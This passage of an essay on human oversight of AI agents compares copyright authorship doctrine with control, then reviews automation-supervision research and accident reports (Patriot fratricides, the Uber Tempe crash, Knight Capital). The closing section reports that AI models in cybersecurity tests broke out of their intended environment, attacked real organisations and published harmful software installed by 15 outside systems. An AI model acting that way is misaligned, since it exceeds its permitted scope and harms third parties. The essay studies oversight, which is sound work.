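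Allen's other argument for adoption comes from *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The court suggested that if a clap of thunder makes a copyist's hand slip, the copyist may adopt the accidental variation and own it. The government answers that the remark wasn't needed to decide the case, and that the slip at least came from the copyist's own hand. Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

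### Editing a picture part by part

The U.S. Copyright Office is much more open to claims of authorship from people who change an output. Some image generators let a user mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that region with a new prompt. According to the Office's report, such tools can let the user control the selection and placement of individual elements, and whether the result qualifies for copyright depends on the case.

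The US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in January 2025. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, made it by generating a picture and then replacing parts of it in about 35 edits. The Office had first refused to register the work, but it reversed that decision after Keirsey supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers how he selected, coordinated and arranged the AI-generated material, but not the individual fragments.

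Keirsey couldn't predict the result of each edit any better than Allen could predict an image. But he could decide where a change was needed, reject a bad result, and keep the rest of the picture while he tried again. He gained control by intervening repeatedly, without predicting any better. His case is therefore the hardest to reconcile with the view that copyright practice shows control requires prediction.

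Keirsey's edits also show how much more control a person has when they can refuse parts of an output instead of only the whole. If he had chosen one of four options in each of 35 regions, he would have been choosing among 4³⁵ possible pictures, about a billion trillion, compared with Allen's 2,496. Similarly, an overseer of the agent that deletes 400 files overnight has only two options if they must approve or refuse the whole list, but can decide exactly which of the listed files to keep if they can refuse individual files.

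In a newer case, Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had AI software render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration because, in its view, the software had generated the expressive elements. Sahni's challenge reached a California court in May 2026. According to IP & Media Law Updates, his facts may be stronger than Allen's because his photograph remains visible in the result. Sahni could presumably predict where the building would appear, but not how the software would paint the sky. If he wins, it will probably be because his own composition survived, which would be weak support for a predictability test.

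Allen's case may matter less as the tools improve. The government says the case doesn't concern the models released since early 2025 that let users revise an image step by step in plain English. With such a model, a user who gets a bunny with high ears can ask for lower ones, and if the edit works as intended, the rest of the bunny stays the same.

### Pollock and the wildlife camera

Defenders of AI-assisted authorship argue that the Office demands too much, since artists have long relied on chance. Jackson Pollock dripped and flung paint without knowing where every drop would land. A wildlife photographer may leave a camera in a forest for a passing animal to trigger. Both can own copyright in the results. If they don't need to foresee the details, it seems unfair to require this of someone who uses Midjourney.

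The U.S. Copyright Office replies in its report that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the texture and the placement of each addition, and used his own body to carry out these choices. The wildlife photographer chose the camera's location, angle, speed and exposure, and perhaps edited the result.

This reply works, but for different reasons in the two cases. Pollock could look at the canvas after each throw and decide what to add next, so his control came mostly from intervention, and he could respond to splashes he hadn't predicted. The wildlife photographer is at home when the camera takes the pictures and can't intervene, but can predict the pictures within limits. They know that every picture will show this clearing from this height, even if they don't know whether it will contain a fox.

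A Midjourney user can claim some of both. Allen could respond to one image by changing the next prompt, and he had some idea of the range of images a prompt would produce. But he couldn't use his next prompt to keep the good half of a picture and change the other half, whereas Pollock could leave one corner of a canvas alone while he painted the rest. And if Midjourney treated Allen's instructions as it treated "low ears", his prompts didn't limit the picture as firmly as fixing a camera to a tree limits what it can photograph.

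The objection is harder to answer if the photographer leaves the camera running for a year, collects 50,000 pictures, and publishes the only good one. Most of what makes it good, such as the fox's leap or the light on the snow, is luck followed by selection, much as in Allen's case. The Office can answer that the photographer owns only the elements that reflect their own choices, as in *Harney*. This is consistent, but it means that some admired photographs have rather thin protection. Allen's complaint about a double standard is therefore somewhat accurate about how people usually think about photography, even if it doesn't entitle him to the whole of his picture.

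### Chinese courts and the record of choices

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Li had chosen and ordered a long list of prompts, set the technical parameters, and adjusted them after seeing the results. The court found that these choices reflected his aesthetic judgement and that he was the author. It ordered Liu, who had used the picture online without permission, to pay 500 yuan.

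A court in Changshu similarly recognized copyright in a picture that its creator had made with Midjourney and then altered in Photoshop. The picture showed a heart-shaped balloon display, but the copyright didn't cover the general idea of such a display, so it didn't stop others from building one.

Other claimants lost. A court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for images of butterfly-shaped chairs made with Midjourney. The designer couldn't reproduce the images or provide records of how she had made and adjusted them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had sided with Li, rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had no original record of the process and offered only a later reconstruction.

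These decisions don't bind other Chinese courts, and the facts differ too much for a direct comparison. But they suggest a disagreement with the United States about what a person has to determine to count as an author. The Beijing court gave Li credit for choices that shaped the picture, even though the software determined most of the details. The American officials focus on who determined those details.

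The refusals put weight on evidence, but failure to reproduce an image is weaker evidence of a lack of control than it looks. A user who saved the prompt, seed and settings may be able to regenerate a picture exactly, while another who made the same choices with equal care may have lost the file. Both had the same control when they made the picture, and they differ only in their record-keeping. A log of prompts, rejected outputs and changes is better evidence because it records the user's choices, and it would have helped in Allen's case too.

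### Credit for details and prevention of harm

Authorship is credit for the details of an existing work, while oversight is meant to prevent harm, most of which depends on only a few details. This difference matters most for vetoes. Suppose one in twenty of Allen's images had shown a real person committing a crime. He could have kept all of those images out of circulation by rejecting them, even though he would have determined almost nothing about the picture he finally accepted. Similarly, a night supervisor who refuses to let an agent delete the payroll prevents that harm, regardless of who deserves credit for the rest of the list. The Office's view that accepting and rejecting count for little toward authorship is therefore a poor reason to dismiss approval as a form of oversight.

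The law already treats authorship and liability for harm separately. Someone who publishes a defamatory AI-generated picture can be liable for publishing it, even if the Copyright Office would find that they authored none of it. They could have decided not to publish it, and for liability it doesn't matter who chose the picture's details.

An overseer also shouldn't worry about every gap that a system fills. In copyright, not specifying the owl's eyes counts against a person's claim to authorship. But a company uses an agent so that its staff don't have to specify everything, much as a newspaper editor leaves the details of a story to the reporter.

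Another reason Allen's method transfers badly to agents is that their failed attempts can do harm. His 2,495 rejected images took him time but hurt nobody, because an image has no effect on others until someone publishes it. An agent that tries 624 ways of moving a database may damage it on the third attempt. Trial and error gives an overseer control only if the attempts are harmless, for example because the agent works on a copy and a person decides whether to replace the original.

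Some of the doctrine does apply to AI agents. The Office is right that effort isn't control, and a supervisor who spends 100 hours approving an agent's actions may have influenced very few of them. It is also right to divide a work into parts and ask who controlled each one. A company could do the same with an agent's job, and might find that its staff control which folders the agent opens but not what it writes in emails. The Chinese courts' interest in records is also useful, because a list of approvals with no refusals or changes doesn't show whether anyone made a choice.

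The bunny's ears and the unwanted cake may be the most useful evidence for oversight. An overseer can tolerate surprises about things they never mentioned, but a system that ignores an explicit instruction is a much more serious problem, especially if the instruction was not to do something. Someone who asks for no cake and gets one can generate another picture, but a company whose agent changes the payroll after being told in a prompt not to touch it may be unable to undo the change. The company should therefore also remove the agent's permission to open the payroll folder.

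## Experiments on people who supervise automation

In the off-switch game, an agent leaves the human's veto in place only if the human makes few enough mistakes, and the human's error rate is an input to the model. Psychologists have measured such error rates since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. Later researchers studied pilots, plant operators and drivers who supervise automatic systems. A stop button or veto is useful only if the person holding it notices a problem, and these experiments suggest that a system's predictability affects how often people do.

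### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers usually automate a job because a machine does it better than a person. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) points out that engineers then ask the person to check that the machine is working and to take over when it isn't, and that people do both badly.

Checking an automated system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, says that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing changes on it. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Having operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can judge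 only whether they look acceptable.

Taking over from a failed machine is hard because the supervisor has to act at once, without time to get a feel for what the process is doing. People who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. The supervisor's manual skills have also faded, just when an unusual fault calls for more skill than normal. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may hold a plane level while ice builds up on a wing, so the pilot first feels the problem when the autopilot disconnects. Bainbridge therefore thinks that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

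*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields that depend on technology and concludes that systems have become faster and more reliable since 1983, but the ironies remain.

### Ten levels of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely used scale that ranks automated systems by how much the computer decides and does without a person. They based it on a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978.

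| Level | What the computer does | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Does the whole job |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | Veto; silence means refusal |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to object, then acts | Veto; silence means consent |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Undo the action or stop later ones, if the system allows it |
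| 8–9 | Acts, and informs a person only on request (8) or when its program calls for it (9) | The same, but may not know there is a reason to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to any person | Nothing |

Researchers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Sharkey's levels for weapons separate the two in the same way.

The scale doesn't measure predictability. A traffic light on a fixed timer belongs at level 10, although anyone who times it can predict its changes to the second.

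A single system can also operate at several levels. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had adopted strict levels of automation for their pilots. Several airlines dropped the levels because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a fixed order. An AI agent similarly operates at several levels if it reads files without asking, waits for approval before deleting one, and sends emails that its user sees only afterwards. It is therefore useful to assign a level only to each kind of action, not to the agent as a whole.

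### Steady performance and complacent supervisors

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who has come to rely on it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator, in four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. The program sometimes missed a fault, which the participant was supposed to catch.

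*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes this design in detail for 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to respond to each one that the program missed. For half the participants, the program caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some and 9 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

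Both groups began at about the same level. After the fourth block, people with the alternating program caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the steady program caught far fewer. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give the averages as 82% and 33% in a 2010 review. Surprisingly, people whose program steadily caught 9 faults did no better than those whose program steadily caught 14. Within this range, then, the program's steadiness affected how well people did, but its success rate did not.

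Consistent performance makes a system easier to predict, but this result suggests it can also make the supervisor worse at stepping in. That is a problem for anyone who equates control with prediction. The steady program is very easy to forecast, because it catches 14 faults and misses two in every ten-minute block. The alternating program is harder to forecast for someone who doesn't know the pattern. Yet the people who supervised the steady program let about two thirds of its misses through, while those who supervised the alternating program let through fewer than one in five.

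These results don't show that machines should fail more often. If the 33% average holds for the program that catches 14 of the 16 faults, that program and its supervisor catch about 14.7 (14, plus a third of the remaining two). The alternating program catches 11.5 on average, and its supervisor catches 82% of the other 4.5, for a total of 15.2. So the worse program did slightly better with an attentive supervisor. But a program that missed only one fault in 200 would beat both without a supervisor. Bainbridge also warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

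Airports keep screeners alert without making the machine worse. Their X-ray systems insert pictures of fictional weapons into images of real luggage and afterwards show the screeners which ones were tests. If a company planted files containing errors to test its reviewers, they would likewise see more errors without the agent making more.

The word "complacency" may also be unfair. The experimenters in the 1992 report told participants to focus on steering and fuel, but also to watch for faults that the program missed. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, detected faults very well however steady the program was. People with too much to do took attention away from the task that seemed to need it least, which is fairly sensible. A night supervisor who has to approve an agent's deletions while answering the phones will probably do the same.

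The supervisor matters most if the automation stops working altogether. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the program caught nothing. People who had used the steady version improved, but they still did worse than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues plausibly suggest, though they didn't test it, that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been between 99% and 100% reliable.

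### Outside the loop

Even a supervisor who notices a failure may not know enough to deal with it. Researchers call such a person "out of the loop". "Situation awareness" is their term for knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying stored rules. After the program failed, people with low awareness of the situation were slower to make decisions. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control people had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris attribute it mainly to the shift from active to passive processing, which is also why a car passenger may be unable to drive a route after watching it from the window.

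A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation generally has this effect. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the computer did and correlated that ranking with people's results using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (every increase in automation goes with a worse result) to +1 (every increase goes with a better one). More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (average tau of +0.51), but to worsen performance after it broke down (−0.34) and reduce situation awareness (−0.29).

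The effect seemed strongest where the computer went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that spanned this change, the average was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is only suggestive, because just two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers wrote up both.

Individual experiments also differ a lot. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which had 30 participants, more automation went with better awareness, and performance after a failure was nearly unrelated to it. In the 1992 report's other experiment, 18 people worked manually for ten minutes, then with one of their three tasks automated for ten minutes, then manually for another ten. They went through this sequence four times and showed no lasting loss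 of skill when they returned to manual control. Short periods outside the loop may do little harm, but people usually automate a job for longer than ten minutes.

Letting people keep part of a task, instead of automating all of it, can help them do the rest of their work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, Hancock (2014) gave twelve professional pilots a flight simulation in which they steered, monitored instruments and attacked targets. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer handled the whole attack, even though they had more to do. This is modest evidence because the sample was small, but it suggests that a real decision keeps people engaged.

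### Approving and objecting

Levels 5 and 6 give the overseer the same power to refuse, so we need evidence to tell which one people use better. Heath Ruff and colleagues compared the two in 2002 with operators who each supervised up to four simulated drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that operators who had to approve each action performed better, rated their awareness of the situation higher and trusted the system more than those who could only object.

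Cummings and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In work on scheduling tasks for several drones, performance could improve when the system acted unless operators objected, and could fall sharply with workload when operators had to approve everything. If each drone asks for approval once a minute and each decision takes twelve seconds, five drones take up all of the operator's time. With ten drones, the operator must leave half the requests unanswered or spend half as long on each.

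One remedy is to give the supervisor fewer, larger decisions. Cummings and Guerlain found that one person could manage up to twelve cruise missiles in an experiment, because the missiles flew and navigated by themselves and the operator dealt only with the mission. Similarly, a person reviewing a file-deleting agent could approve "delete the temporary files older than a year" instead of 400 separate deletions. The reviewer would then have time to think, but would have to judge which files the instruction will cover, so vetoing plans depends more on prediction than vetoing single steps does.

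Approval can also become a habit. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and others in which operators accepted or rejected plans proposed by combat drones. The operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and with more automation they destroyed more things that weren't targets. People showed the same complacency in the flight simulator, but here a person had formally approved every mistake.

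*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports the most informative experiment on approval. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the plane's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead.

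They did particularly badly when the instruction was fine but the automation was going to carry it out wrongly. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Suppose a pilot asks for a lower altitude and the system also changes the speed. A pilot who checks only the altitude will find it correct and approve.

Olson and Sarter attribute these failures partly to poor feedback from the system and partly to the pilots' difficulty anticipating what it would do next. An overseer with a veto still has to predict, because they need an idea of what the system ought to do before they can see that anything is wrong with what it announces.

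Careful approval also adds work. Bainbridge describes a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. If a reviewer has to redo an agent's work to be sure of it, the company may save little by using the agent.

### Notice, decide and act before the deadline

An overseer can intervene successfully only if

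*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm).

The first term is the time the person needs to notice a problem, the second is the time they need to decide what to do, and the third is the time the command needs to take effect. The right side is the time until nobody can prevent or undo the harm. The first term and the right side are both measured from the first sign of trouble, and the three terms on the left follow one after another.

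In the example of the agent that deletes 400 files in two minutes, a stop signal that takes five minutes is too slow even if the overseer notices and decides instantly. Suppose the company shortens the signal to five seconds, and the overseer takes 20 seconds to notice a bad deletion and ten to decide. The agent deletes about 117 more files before it stops. If the company can restore deleted files for 30 days, the same overseer has plenty of time, because the deadline is 30 days away.

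The condition also explains the difference between approving and objecting. A system that acts unless someone objects sets a deadline for objecting, whereas one that waits for approval sets none, although the situation may change while it waits. According to Cummings and colleagues, Patriot missile crews had about 15 seconds to object, with displays that were confusing and often wrong.

Driving is the best-studied case. Some cars drive themselves, but the driver must take over when the car requests it. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes and found an average of about 2.7 seconds.

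For example, if a car travelling at 100 km/h signals the driver to take over 150 metres before an obstacle, it would hit the obstacle in 5.4 seconds without braking. The car needs roughly 55 metres to stop on a dry road, so the driver has to start braking within 3.4 seconds. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds avoids the crash with 0.7 seconds to spare, while one who takes four seconds hits the obstacle despite taking over before the collision.

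An average takeover time is a poor guide to who crashes. If nine drivers take two seconds to take over and one takes nine seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds, but one in ten hits the obstacle. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note of their own analysis that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from those outliers. The studies with longer average times also had a wider spread.

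Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at another task, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. These figures may therefore understate takeover times on real roads, where a driver's first takeover may be the dangerous one. Some drivers will also be looking at a phone, as the safety driver was before the fatal Tempe crash in 2018.

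A fast takeover also isn't necessarily a good one. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that drivers who have more time available generally take longer to resume control and then perform better, presumably because they use the time to look around. So designers can't treat the time a person needs as a fixed quantity to subtract from the deadline. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane has met the timing condition but had little control over the result.

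Waiting also brings information, which makes it harder to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, prepared air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers for a future system in which aircraft choose their own routes and the controller steps in only when necessary. A controller who steps in early has little evidence and may divert a flight that would have been fine, but one who waits until the danger is clear has little time left to resolve it. Even a perfectly alert supervisor with a fast stop button faces this choice, and a better forecast of each aircraft's path would make it easier.

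Bainbridge holds that faults that develop within seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors, need an automatic response because a person has no time to act. If engineers can't make that response reliable, and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do that automatically too. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can wipe a database in one command. Nobody can intervene while the command runs, so the company has to prevent it, require approval for it, or make it reversible.

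### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for building machines that work with people. Under this method, designers start from how a person and a robot depend on each other during a task, and they should support three things. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's state and understanding of the task. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

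Any two of these abilities (seeing, predicting and directing) are of limited use without the third. If an overseer can see and predict an agent's actions but can't direct it, they can't stop it from deleting payroll records, for example. If they can predict and direct it but can't see what it is doing, they don't know when a prediction has failed. If they can see and direct it but can't predict anything about it, they can't tell a normal action from an abnormal one. Olson and Sarter's pilots were close to that last position, because they could see the proposal and refuse it but didn't know what to expect.

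Coactive design is a proposal for how to build systems, not experimental evidence, but it helps with the tension between prediction and stepping in because it suggests that different kinds of prediction affect supervisors differently. A supervisor who is told that an agent gets it right 99% of the time has a reason to stop looking. If the supervisor is told instead that the agent should delete about 400 files, all from the temporary folder, they can compare that with what they see and notice the first deletion from another folder. The steady program in the flight simulator offered only the first kind of prediction, because it missed the same number of faults in each block but nobody could tell which ones it would miss.

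Designers can support the second kind by having an agent state its plan before it starts and having the system raise an alarm when the agent departs from it. Bainbridge similarly suggests that displays show target values next to actual ones, but notes that a computer able to work out the right values can also do the comparing, and that an operator won't watch a display that almost never shows a problem. Software should therefore compare the agent's actions with its plan, and a person should decide what to do about a departure.

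### Feeling in control

Supervisors may also misjudge how much control they have. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused something the "sense of agency". They often measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which people tend to judge as shorter when they acted voluntarily.

In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this method with people who supervised a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. As the computer took over more of the task, participants judged the interval between action and effect to be longer and said they felt less in control. Their sense of control was roughly accurate, since they were doing less.

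People can also feel that they intended an outcome they did not cause. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and a partner moved a computer cursor together over pictures of small objects. The partner, who secretly worked for the experimenters, sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. Participants who heard that object's name through headphones just before the stop were more inclined to say they had intended it. Similarly, a reviewer who is thinking "delete that one" when a proposal to delete it appears may feel responsible for a decision the agent would have carried out anyway.

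Asking staff whether they feel in control of an agent therefore doesn't establish that they are. A better test is to plant errors and see whether staff catch them. But the feeling still matters, because a supervisor who feels like a spectator will probably watch less closely, which makes their formal power to intervene less useful.

### Students, simulators and rare failures

Most of these results come from people who learned a simplified task in an afternoon. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants other than students, and that one of the four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Together, those four show no clear pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed operators in a full nuclear control room simulator. Automating more of the operators' procedures made no difference to their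 routine performance and improved their awareness of the situation.

This is a good reason not to apply the meta-analysis directly to a power station. It is weaker evidence that professionals are immune, because the analysis counted any statistically insignificant difference as no difference, and an experiment with a few experts can easily miss a real effect. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. All of Olson and Sarter's participants were qualified on the aircraft they were flying.

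*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes mixed findings on drivers who supervise cars that steer and brake for themselves. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others did not. Drivers also tend to take over faster in simple simulators, where they have nothing else to do, than in more demanding experiments.

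Laboratory tasks also require less judgment than supervising AI agents, and this difference is hard to fix. Participants in the flight simulator only had to look at a gauge to know whether it was in range. A person who reviews an agent's work may look carefully at a proposed deletion and still not know whether anyone needs the file. An experiment that measures how often people look therefore can't establish how often they would judge an agent's work correctly.

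Experimenters also need frequent failures to have something to measure. Even the better of the two steady programs missed a fault every five minutes. If an agent makes one serious mistake in a thousand nightly jobs, its supervisor will wait nearly three years on average for the first one, and no laboratory can reproduce that. People who miss two thirds of faults after an hour, when faults come every few minutes, are unlikely to do better after three years without one.

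## Accident investigations: which kind of control failed

Some failures are too rare to study in a laboratory but happen in real use. Official investigators then reconstruct what the system did, sometimes second by second, and what the people around it knew and could have done. We can use their reports to work out which kind of control was missing and whether anyone had believed it was there.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

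On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both of the Tornado's airmen.

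According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, four times as long as the 15 seconds Cummings and colleagues give for objecting to a launch. But they had limited information about other air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The computer identified missiles largely by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

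This crew had a veto in the strict sense, because the attack could not happen unless they acted. IHL also required them to call off an attack once it became apparent that the target wasn't military, but nothing on their screen could have shown them that.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the launchers were on standby, so they couldn't fire. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered them to "ready" as a preparation, apparently believing that a person would still have to approve the shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

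The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the poor identification of friendly aircraft, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have classified about 99.98% of sorties correctly, yet about half of the missile symbols the crews saw would have been friendly aircraft.

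### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

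| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the car begins to slow gradually |
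| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |

The software kept predicting the wrong path for Herzberg. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continually classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

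Uber's engineers, however, expected the software to make mistakes. They therefore put an operator in the car and held back the brakes, fearing that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to handle emergencies but got no alert when the one-second delay began. The NTSB also notes that Uber expected operators to step in only if a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misclassified something. An operator who followed that rule would have let some errors continue until little time remained to react.

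The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car was covering about 20 metres a second and could have stopped in about 22 metres on that road, so hard braking had to begin roughly 1.1 seconds before the car would have reached Herzberg. An operator who needed 2.7 seconds to take over, the average in the driving studies, had to notice the danger 3.8 seconds before impact. The radar had detected her almost two seconds before that.

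The software could do much less to prevent the crash. Uber had capped its braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how fast the braking could increase, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. The design also didn't allow maximum braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while the test system was driving.

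The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. A camera in the car had been filming the operator, but no one had corrected her behaviour as a result. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

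A veto would have been little use here, since nobody can approve each movement of a car in traffic. But Uber could have let the car brake first and the operator overrule it. The operator could then have safely decided later. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's safety systems on and allowed its own software to brake as hard as its limits permitted, even when braking couldn't prevent a collision.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

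Staff at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, noticed an accident almost at once but couldn't stop it, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned the old code on. The old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never tested the old code again.

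On 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails about the error at 8:01 a.m., and 97 of them reached staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

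Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and its monitoring tool gave no alarms, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. According to the SEC, one attempted repair made things worse, because staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

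Most of the delay relevant to the timing condition came after somebody had noticed the problem. The staff tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the router, although they didn't need to understand it to know that something was badly wrong. Cutting the connection would have left some customers' orders unfilled, which was a minor harm compared with losing $10 million a minute, but a firm has to decide in advance who may make that decision.

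At about 1,500 trades a second, nobody could have vetoed the orders individually. A veto would have been useful earlier, when a second technician could have checked the installation, seen that it had missed a server, and refused to let it go live. Knight had no rule requiring such a check.

A limit enforced by software would also have worked without anyone predicting the fault. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second.

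A US rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first enforcement action under that rule (SEC, 2013).

### AI agents outside their test environment

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems by setting them exercises against fictional companies. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such tests.

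The developers had made a bounded prediction that, whatever a model did, its effects would stay inside the test environment. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew this. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

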